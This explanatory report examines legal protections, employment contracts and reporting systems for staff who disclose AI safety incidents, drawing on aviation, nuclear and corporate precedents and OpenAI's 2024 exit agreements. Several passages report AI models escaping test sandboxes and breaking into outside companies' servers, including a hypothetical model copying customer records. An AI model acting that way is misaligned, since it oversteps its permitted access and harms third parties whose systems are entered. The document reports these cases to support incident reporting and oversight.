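# Employee Reporting of Critical AI Safety Incidents: Legal Protection, Company Policies and Contracts

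## What an AI safety incident report is, and what the law protected before AI statutes

An AI safety incident report is an account by someone who works on an AI system of an event that caused serious harm, nearly did, or revealed a risk of it. Examples include a model escaping its test environment, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a test in which a model gave real help with building a weapon. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, limits the term "critical safety incident" to a short list of grave cases, such as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Reporting an incident is a form of whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Employment law and the insider's contracts largely determine what happens to her afterward, as they did long before legislatures wrote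 AI statutes.

### An unlogged incident and three routes for reporting it

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco tests how well an unreleased model can break into computer systems. The test network should have no internet connection, but she finds in the logs that it did, and that in three runs the model reached a real business's server, guessed a password and copied customer records. She tells her manager, who replies that a colleague has since closed the connection, nobody outside has complained and the launch is nine days away. He decides not to record the event. Unless the business discovers the break-in itself, it will hear of it only from her or one of the few colleagues who read the same logs.

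The invented case stays close to real events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got onto the open internet and broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the review took place in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic began the review only because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic says that nobody at the company knew of the open connection before the review, whereas somebody does in the invented case.

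*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) sorts disclosures by who receives them: the employer, a government body, or anyone else. The engineer could report internally to her manager's superior, a compliance team, an anonymous line or the board. An internal report can achieve the most in the least time, since a person with authority can halt the tests, call the business and delay the launch on the same afternoon. It also keeps confidential material inside the company. But she has to bypass her manager, and so few people read those logs that an anonymous line would do little to hide her identity. The people who decide may also want the launch as much as her manager does, and if they side with him, she will have exposed herself without changing anything.

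An external report goes to a public authority, such as a regulator, an attorney general or a legislature. Unlike colleagues, officials can demand documents, warn potential victims and sue. However, external reporting is slower than internal reporting, the employee loses control over what follows, and she will probably want a lawyer before she hands over anything confidential. The authority also needs a mandate to act. California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. In 2024, a Microsoft software engineer reported both internally and externally, telling the company's board and the Federal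 Trade Commission that Microsoft's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), an opinion piece that argues for stronger protection, reports that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

Public disclosure means telling the press, the public or a private organisation. It can prompt a company to disclose an incident it had decided to keep quiet. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, and Google made this public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. But public disclosure gives the engineer the least legal protection, and her employer may dismiss her and sue her for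 breach of confidence. A newspaper account of how a model defeats a common defence may also teach the method to people who want to use it.

### How ordinary employment terms discourage reports

A company could retaliate against an engineer for reporting a safety incident even if it never forbade her to report. Most American employees work at will, so unless a contract says otherwise, their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason the law does not prohibit, or without giving a reason. The company could include the engineer in a round of layoffs two months after her report, and she would then have to show that the report was the cause.

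Dismissal could also cost the engineer equity. AI companies pay employees largely in shares or rights to shares, which vest in instalments, often over four years. An employee who leaves forfeits whatever has not vested. If the engineer received a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years and is dismissed after eighteen months, she loses $1.25 million on top of her salary. She may also lose vested equity. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, recalled in InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that under the company's sign-on agreements, people could lose vested equity if they were dismissed for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality.

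She also signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when she joined. It forbids her to share confidential information outside the company, and companies usually define that broadly enough to include test logs. A court might well refuse to enforce the NDA against someone who reported a real danger to the authorities, but she cannot be sure of that beforehand. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, argues that this uncertainty deters people, so even an unenforceable NDA can keep them quiet. It adds that a company may adopt such terms out of caution, without wanting to silence anyone, and that few people turn down a job because of them.

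A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. If newspapers had reported the break-in, an engineer bound by such a clause still could not write that her manager had been wrong to hide it. The clause often appears in a separation agreement, which a company asks a departing employee to sign, usually in return for money or equity. Such agreements commonly add a promise not to sue. A person who has just lost her income therefore has to weigh a certain payment against the freedom to speak publicly about something she may never want to discuss, and many people would take the payment. Until OpenAI withdrew the terms in 2024, its exit papers made departing staff either accept a lifelong non-disparagement duty or give up equity that had already vested.

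Trade secret law binds an employee even if she has not signed a contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Wrongful disclosure can lead to a lawsuit and even criminal charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has granted immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

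### California Labor Code section 1102.5

No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, including railways and food, and for complaints about workplace safety. Courts in many states also treat a firing as wrongful if it violates a clearly established public policy. CalChamber, which advises employers in California, warns them that firing someone for reporting violations of law would probably be wrongful on this ground even if no statute prohibited it. Even a lawyer would find it hard to predict how a court would apply this doctrine to a new kind of AI danger. For most people who build frontier models, the most important protection was a state statute, California Labor Code section 1102.5, because most of the companies have their headquarters in California.

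The section covers every industry. In the text that FindLaw publishes, current to January 2025, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule. She does not have to be right or to report internally first. She is protected even if finding such problems is her job, which matters for employees who do safety testing. The section also protects an employee whom the employer only suspects of having reported or of being about to report. Employers may not adopt rules or policies that prevent such disclosures, and they may not punish an employee for refusing to take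 part in something unlawful.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can recover her losses, her lawyer's fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The penalty alone will hardly trouble a company with revenue in the billions, but such a company will probably worry about having its internal documents read out at trial.

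The section does not list journalists among the protected recipients. It also leaves employers free to act against employees who break trade secret confidentiality.

### Danger without illegality

Section 1102.5 protects a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation of law, and the engineer may not have a violation to report. The main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at her company intended the model to access one. The company may have a duty to notify the people whose records the model copied, depending on what the records contained. Lawyers could disagree about whether she had reasonable cause.

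The courts may eventually settle part of this. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards created a public nuisance and broke the law on unfair business practices. If the state wins, an employee who reports a similar escape will be reporting a violation of law. The complaint arguably already gives her a better claim to reasonable cause. An engineer deciding whether to report in 2024 or 2025 had no comparable case to cite.

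Section 1102.5 did not cover some other dangers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who worked on the tests takes the results to the government. Unless the release broke some law or regulation, section 1102.5 did not protect her, and neither did the federal immunity for trade secrets, which also depends on a suspected violation. California does protect reports of some hazards even when no law is broken, but these are hazards to employees rather than to the public. For example, a whistleblower notice at CSUDH, a California State University campus, lists unsafe working conditions with reference to employee safety or health.

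Contractors were the other gap. The Institute for Law & AI reads section 1102.5 as covering only employees, and notes that AI companies frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The gap is somewhat narrower than that reading suggests. The section treats certain "client employers" as employers, so a worker placed at an AI company by a staffing agency may have a claim against both. A contractor who works full time for one company for years might also persuade a court that she is really an employee. A self-employed specialist on a three-month contract can make neither argument. The section also leaves a gap for outside testing firms. One such firm, Irregular, ran or hosted the tests in which both Anthropic's and Google's models broke out, and its staff were well placed to see what happened. Section 1102.5 can stop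 a testing firm from punishing its own employees, but it does not clearly stop an AI company from dropping a testing firm whose employees have talked to a regulator.

### New York's broader rule

New York law avoids both gaps. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes either is unlawful or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Its definition of employee includes former employees, as well as independent contractors who have no employees of their own. The tester with the biological weapon results would have a good claim in New York, whether she was on the payroll or on a short contract.

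Before the New York legislature amended section 740, judges routinely dismissed claims over violations that created no specific danger to public health, according to a decision on the New York Courts site. An employee who reported tax evasion or sexual harassment could therefore lose her job without a remedy. The amendment, which came from a 2021 bill, extended protection to reports of illegal conduct that creates no such danger. The current text also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

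In one respect New York asks more of the employee than California does. Before going to a public body she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time for correction. The statute lifts this duty in five situations:

- the danger to the public is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence;
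- the practice could endanger the welfare of a minor;
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

The engineer with the unlogged break-in has already told her manager and heard his answer, so the duty to tell her employer first would not stop her. She would have more difficulty showing a "substantial" danger to public safety. A guessed password and some copied records may not amount to one, even though it is alarming that a model obtained them unprompted, and she might have to rely on illegality instead. An employee who wins can get her job back, or pay in place of it, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. If her case had no basis in law or fact, a court may order her to pay the employer's legal fees. Section 740 gives reports to the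 press no more protection than California law does. The statute was also of little use to most of the people at issue, because they worked on the other side of the country.

### Why the gap is wide for AI

In older industries, known dangers are often illegal because regulators have spent decades writing rules against them. A worker who sees a blocked fire exit can cite the regulation. AI companies face dangers that no regulator has yet described, and they largely decide for themselves which ones are worth recording. Google said it did not publicly disclose the May break-ins because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real, although Google did inform the three companies and federal authorities. Other observers considered the same events a serious containment failure. An employee who agreed with them would have been disputing Google's judgement,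 with no obvious rule to cite.

OpenAI acknowledged in a September 2026 statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, when it appears in training, testing or use. The company promised its own framework, but Fortune (2026) found safety researchers who doubted that a voluntary one would be enough. A voluntary framework also does little to protect employees who report. Under section 1102.5 alone, an employee who reveals that her company ignored its own framework has no protection unless the lapse also breaks a statute or regulation.

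## What aviation, nuclear power and corporate hotlines had shown about reporting

American aviation and nuclear regulators tried to get safety reports from people with good reasons to stay silent long before AI companies set up reporting lines. The aviation regulator offers pilots who report some relief from its own penalties, while the nuclear rules protect workers from retaliation by their employers. Economists and accounting researchers have also studied whistleblowing in ordinary companies, where there are enough cases for statistical analysis.

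### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, after an identical misunderstanding. The United pilots told their company, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

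The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It soon concluded that it should not receive the reports itself and handed that work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency did this to keep reporters anonymous and collect more information. NASA's system opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a problem. They do not have to allege a violation and can, for example, report a confusing procedure or a faulty navigation aid.

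A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form on paper or online. Her name and contact details go in a separate part of it, the identification strip.
2. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached.
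3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA takes out the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy.
5. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or other people in the report. It adds the reports that merit fuller analysis to a public database and destroys the originals.

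After NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter, it no longer has her name, so nobody can obtain it from NASA. This also means that analysts cannot contact her if they think of more questions later.

The FAA adds a limited immunity. It promises not to ask NASA for the reports and not to use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence provided that:

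- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace by mistake and reports it that week will therefore probably keep her licence, but reporting does not protect a pilot who did it on purpose. Pilots have also lost cases that fell in between. In one described by the law firm Shackelford, the NTSB agreed with a judge that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. The immunity covers only the FAA's penalties and does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot.

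According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, reports to the system rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order repairs, but organisations do respond to its alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

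The volume of reports suggests that aviation workers trust the system, although some pilots may file mainly to secure the waiver, and some of the growth may come from airlines forwarding copies of their internal reports. The volume does not prove that the system made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed over the same decades, and there is no similar American aviation industry without the system for comparison. Better evidence comes from individual cases in which the record shows a hazard, then a report, then a correction.

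### The nuclear rule against retaliation

Nuclear workers who raise safety concerns have had more to fear from their managers than from the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, therefore forbids licence holders and their contractors to punish them for it. *Employee protection* (2011), section 10 CFR 50.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, protects employees who tell the NRC or their employer about a possible violation of nuclear requirements, refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing it out, ask the NRC to act, or testify before Congress or in other official proceedings.

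A worker who believes her employer has retaliated has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and compensate her. The NRC can separately fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence. The company can still discipline her for legitimate reasons, and the rule does not protect a worker who deliberately caused a violation on her own initiative.

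The rule also covers contracts. No agreement about employment, including the settlement of a retaliation complaint, may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected reports. A clause that would discourage a worker from reporting can therefore break the rule even if no court would enforce it.

### The "safety-conscious work environment"

By the 1990s the NRC had concluded that punishing retaliation after the fact was not enough, because other workers saw what had happened to a colleague and kept quiet. The NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) described the safety-conscious work environment it expected employers to maintain, in which employees can take concerns to their managers and to the NRC without fear of retaliation. The employer reviews each concern promptly, ranks it by its importance to safety, resolves it and tells the employee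 the outcome.

The NRC advised but did not require companies to offer channels besides the line manager, such as an ombudsman, the quality assurance group or a dedicated employee concerns programme. It judged that the success of these programmes depended mainly on visible support from management and on what employees thought of them. It also suggested, but did not require, a "holding period" in which the employer keeps paying a worker who alleges retaliation until the dispute is resolved.

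The NRC also considered whether workers must tell their employer first, as New York's section 740 generally requires. Its draft policy leaned that way, but after commenters warned that this could deter people from approaching the regulator, the NRC removed the sentence that most strongly suggested such a duty. In the final version, the NRC said that it normally expects employees to inform the employer before or at the same time as the NRC, because the employer knows the plant and can act fastest, but that they may come to the NRC whenever they wish. It warned companies that it would look closely at any case in which they punished someone for going straight to the regulator.

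### How reporting failed at Millstone

The three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut had an employee concerns programme throughout the years when its managers were punishing people who used it. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) noted that the owner's own reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers left problems unsolved and tended to punish employees who raised them. The company failed to carry out the reviews' recommendations effectively. Workers went directly to the regulator, making an average of 42 allegations a year.

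All three reactors were out of operation by then. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) reports that NRC inspectors, the owner and an independent contractor each investigated and traced the build-up of safety problems to workers' fear of retaliation. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, a record at the time, but repair costs and lost revenue from the idle reactors were far larger and nearly bankrupted it. The 1996 order also describes weak leadership and low standards, so fear was probably not the only cause.

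The NRC would not let any of the reactors restart until the company had a plan for handling concerns and an NRC-approved outside organisation to oversee the plan. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not soften its findings before the NRC saw them. Its contract also barred it from working for the owner for a year after the oversight ended, so that it would not be tempted to write flattering reports to win more business.

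Even this did not prevent retaliation. In August 1997, ten months after the order, Millstone dismissed two contract engineers who had questioned a technical manual for motor-operated valves. Their supervisor said that one had been insubordinate and the other had missed deadlines. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1999) explains why investigators did not accept these as the only reasons. The dismissals came soon after the engineers raised their concerns, the supervisor had written nothing about their performance until two days before he recommended dismissing them, and he and his manager were under pressure to finish the manual on schedule. The legal and contracts departments had reviewed the dismissals without asking for evidence.

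This time the internal programme worked. It found that the company had retaliated, as did Little Harbor, and by September the company had told the NRC. The company withdrew the dismissals, offered both engineers their jobs back and created an executive board to review any proposed discipline more severe than a verbal warning. The NRC still proposed an $88,000 penalty about nineteen months after the dismissals. It held the plant's owner responsible even though the engineers and the supervisor who wanted them dismissed all worked for contractors.

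An NRC review team found that Millstone's owner had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995, but did not find enough evidence that it had done so in three dismissals in 1996. Even a regulator with its own investigators and access to the plant could not always establish why a company had dismissed someone, and an employee suing on her own will usually have less evidence.

One reactor at Millstone restarted in July 1998. In *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999), the NRC's senior staff official, recommended ending the oversight, citing better investigations, favourable employee surveys and a substantial fall in allegations to the NRC. Millstone is a single plant, and it changed its managers, procedures and training at about the same time, so nobody can say which remedies worked. The case does show that a reporting programme can exist for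 years without protecting employees.

### Studies of ordinary companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with about 17% of detections, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly altered as a result.

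In health care, where much of the revenue comes from the government, an employee who exposes fraud can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In the study's sample, employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Rewards are a plausible explanation, but this is only a correlation, and the industries differ in many other ways. The sample also includes only frauds that were eventually exposed, so it omits any that stayed hidden because employees kept quiet.

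Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos come closer to showing cause in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). They studied increases in unemployment benefits, which American states make at different times and by different amounts. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, and retaliation therefore less frightening, without changing how dangerous a workplace is. They found that employees filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace safety agency when benefits rose. This shows cause only if nothing else that would increase complaints changed in those states at the same time. With that reservation, the paper is the best evidence among these studies that fear of financial loss keeps people silent.

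*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, found that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines afterwards. Managers often assume instead that many hotline reports mean a troubled company. The study used more than a million internal reports from roughly a thousand listed American companies, supplied by NAVEX, the largest seller of such systems. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

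This is also a correlation. Reports may let managers fix problems before they reach a court, or well-run companies may have both more trusting employees and fewer legal problems. The study is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, but weaker evidence that installing a hotline will reduce a company's legal costs.

NAVEX also publishes benchmarks from its customers. In 2023, the median company received about 1.6 reports per 100 employees. Somewhat more than half of the reports were anonymous, and investigators substantiated a little under half of those they closed. These figures describe only companies that bought a hotline, and a large share of the reports concern workplace conduct, such as harassment or unfair treatment, rather than technical danger. Still, they give companies a reason not to dismiss anonymous reports as mostly unfounded.

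### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The failure before the TWA crash closely resembles a recent case in AI. Anthropic looked for break-ins in its own tests only because OpenAI had disclosed one. A shared reporting system like NASA's could pass such warnings between companies even when the company that had the incident would rather not disclose it.

Hiding a reporter's identity would be much harder in AI than in aviation. Any of the thousands of crew members who use Los Angeles airport could have complained about its markings, but only a few people may have read the logs of a given AI test. Removing the details that could identify the reporter would leave investigators with little information.

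Aviation's bargain also depends on a regulator that can waive penalties, whereas an AI engineer mostly fears her employer. In that respect she is more like the Millstone engineers, whose supervisor saw them as obstacles to a deadline. But the NRC could keep a reactor shut until its owner treated workers properly, while before the AI statutes no American agency could have kept a model off the market because its developer mistreated workers.

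An engineer working on frontier AI models can also lose far more from retaliation than an ordinary worker. Unemployment benefits replace part of an ordinary wage for some months, which would matter little to an engineer who would forfeit a large grant of unvested shares. She has only a handful of possible employers if she wants to keep working on frontier models, and a reputation for causing trouble could reach all of them. The finding that people report more when they have less to lose from retaliation probably holds for her, but nobody can infer from the benefits study how much protection would persuade her to report.

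Nuclear inspectors can check a valve manual against written requirements, but AI researchers often have no such standard for settling disagreements about how serious an incident was. An AI company that counts a report as substantiated only when someone has broken a rule will therefore classify some of its most important reports as unsubstantiated. NASA avoids this problem by accepting reports of hazards as well as violations.

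Researchers cannot repeat Stubben and Welch's comparison for AI, and may not be able to for many years, because there are too few frontier developers and the history of accidents is too short. Companies will find a lack of reports especially hard to interpret. The NRC treated the fall in allegations at Millstone as good news only because staff surveys and its own inspections supported that conclusion. An AI company that receives no reports would need similar checks before concluding that its employees had nothing to report.

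## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter in 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the loss of equity they had already earned. The report gave outsiders reason to doubt that former employees' silence meant they had little to criticise. It came out as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, were leaving. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as NBC Los Angeles reported.

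### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI employees received much of their pay in units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed the units, employees who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. Those who did not sign lost all their units, including vested ones, and had to return certain payments they had already received. Because a general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, employees who read this clause on joining had little reason to expect that the release would also restrict what they could say.

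The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff went much further. In return for keeping her vested units, and for nothing else, the employee agreed to:

- give up her legal claims against the company as far as the law allowed, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing;
- refrain from disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone outside the company, if they were reasonably calculated to harm its reputation;
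- keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family;
- pay damages if she broke these promises, and hand back the equity.

The ban on disparagement had no end date and made no exception for true statements or for criticism based on public facts. The secrecy clause made it hard for her to warn colleagues who had not yet resigned. She was also liable if her husband talked about the terms. Disputes went to private arbitration, and the loser generally had to pay the winner's legal fees.

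Under the release, employees could still give information to a state or federal agency or take part in an investigation. But this exception appeared in a paragraph about lawsuits, several pages before the ban on disparagement, so an employee without a lawyer could easily have missed it. The release also required employees to give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. If a court or agency ordered them to provide information, they had to notify OpenAI's human resources department.

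She had little time to find a lawyer. The equity agreement allowed 60 days to sign the release, but the release became void if she did not sign within seven. Vox saw emails in which OpenAI resisted requests for one or two more weeks and warned that not signing could affect the person's equity. Most of the former employees gave in. When one refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be able to sell them.

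That second threat could be nearly as serious. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell only in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company organises with outside investors. The equity documents let OpenAI decide who could take part. A former employee might therefore own units worth millions of dollars on paper and be unable to sell them.

### What refusal could cost

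Suppose an employee received units worth $4 million and left after 30 months. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of the grant vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. She would have vested $1 million after the first year and $1.5 million over the next 18 months, for a total of $2.5 million. She would have lost the remaining $1.5 million regardless of what she signed.

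If she refused to sign and OpenAI carried out the threat in its papers, she also lost the $2.5 million. If OpenAI only excluded her from tender offers, she kept the units but could not sell them. According to Fortune (2024), each participant in the December 2024 tender offer could sell up to $10 million of vested stock issued more than two years earlier. Her whole holding would have qualified. If sellers offered more stock than the buyer wanted, current employees had priority over former ones.

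A threat could work even if she doubted that OpenAI would carry it out. If she put the chance at one in ten, refusing to sign had an expected cost of $250,000, before legal fees. Signing had no immediate downside and would hurt her later only if she wanted to say something the agreement prohibited.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Tech employees generally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned.

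### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first Vox report. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known its documents contained a threat to do so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents that cast doubt on these accounts. Altman had signed the equity documents in April 2023, and Kwon had signed an exit letter that contained the same threat. The signatures do not prove that either man read every clause. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

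On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees. By the end of July, OpenAI had told senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees.

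The company was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. This statement did not bind the company, and the equity documents still gave it discretion over who could sell.

The release emails also left some recipients unsure of what they could say. Several replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on an online forum. One had been told that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Another's email lifted his duties not to disparage the company or recruit its staff, but did not mention secrecy. He could now criticise OpenAI, but perhaps could not reveal that he had once been barred from doing so, so he asked for permission and got it. A third pointed out that only a document signed by both sides could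 change the agreement, which left the legal effect of an email unclear.

The post estimated from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed. It asked those not bound by the agreement to say so publicly, so that readers could infer something from the silence of the rest. The list included senior staff at the American and British government AI safety institutes, and the post questioned whether they could judge a company they had promised not to criticise. Several people on the list replied that they had never signed. The 500 figure is best read as an upper estimate of how many people OpenAI might have silenced, since nobody outside the company knew who had signed.

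The clause may also have silenced fewer people than its wording suggests. One former employee, who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said they had signed but had never worried about the financial penalties. This person thought confidentiality agreements deterred criticism more, because they cover everything an employee learns at work, while a non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public information. Companies also had informal ways to punish critics, such as making life harder for their friends who still worked there. OpenAI's concessions in May 2024 left both the confidentiality agreements and these informal pressures in place.

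### Anthropic's severance agreements

The controversy soon reached Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had come to see this as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one could now say so. But Anthropic did not immediately release everyone from these clauses, and said it would continue to honour existing obligations, for instance under mutual agreements.

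Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, had signed such a clause in return for cash. He had no equity to lose and described no improper treatment by the company. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and he had not seriously considered refusing the money. His agreement also had a secrecy term, and Anthropic released him from both when he asked in 2024.

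Anthropic offered a departing employee something extra for her silence, which is much easier to refuse than OpenAI's threat to take away what departing employees already had. But once an employee has signed, the effect on the public is similar, especially if she may not mention the agreement, because listeners cannot tell whether she has no criticism or has agreed not to voice it.

### The Right to Warn letter

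On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Neel Nanda. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

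The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill part of that gap, except that confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower law did not help enough, in their view, because it concentrated on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

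1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
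4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most contentious, and the signatories attached conditions to it. They said employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. The argument is that a company has little reason to build a good reporting process if a poor one lets it keep dangers secret, but has a reason if an ignored employee might go to a newspaper.

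In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gave an example of how this might work. A company promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days, but an employee reports a concern and hears nothing in that time. She then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential material as she can. By contrast, Saunders considered it unacceptable for an employee to ignore a working process and post a rant that gives away intellectual property.

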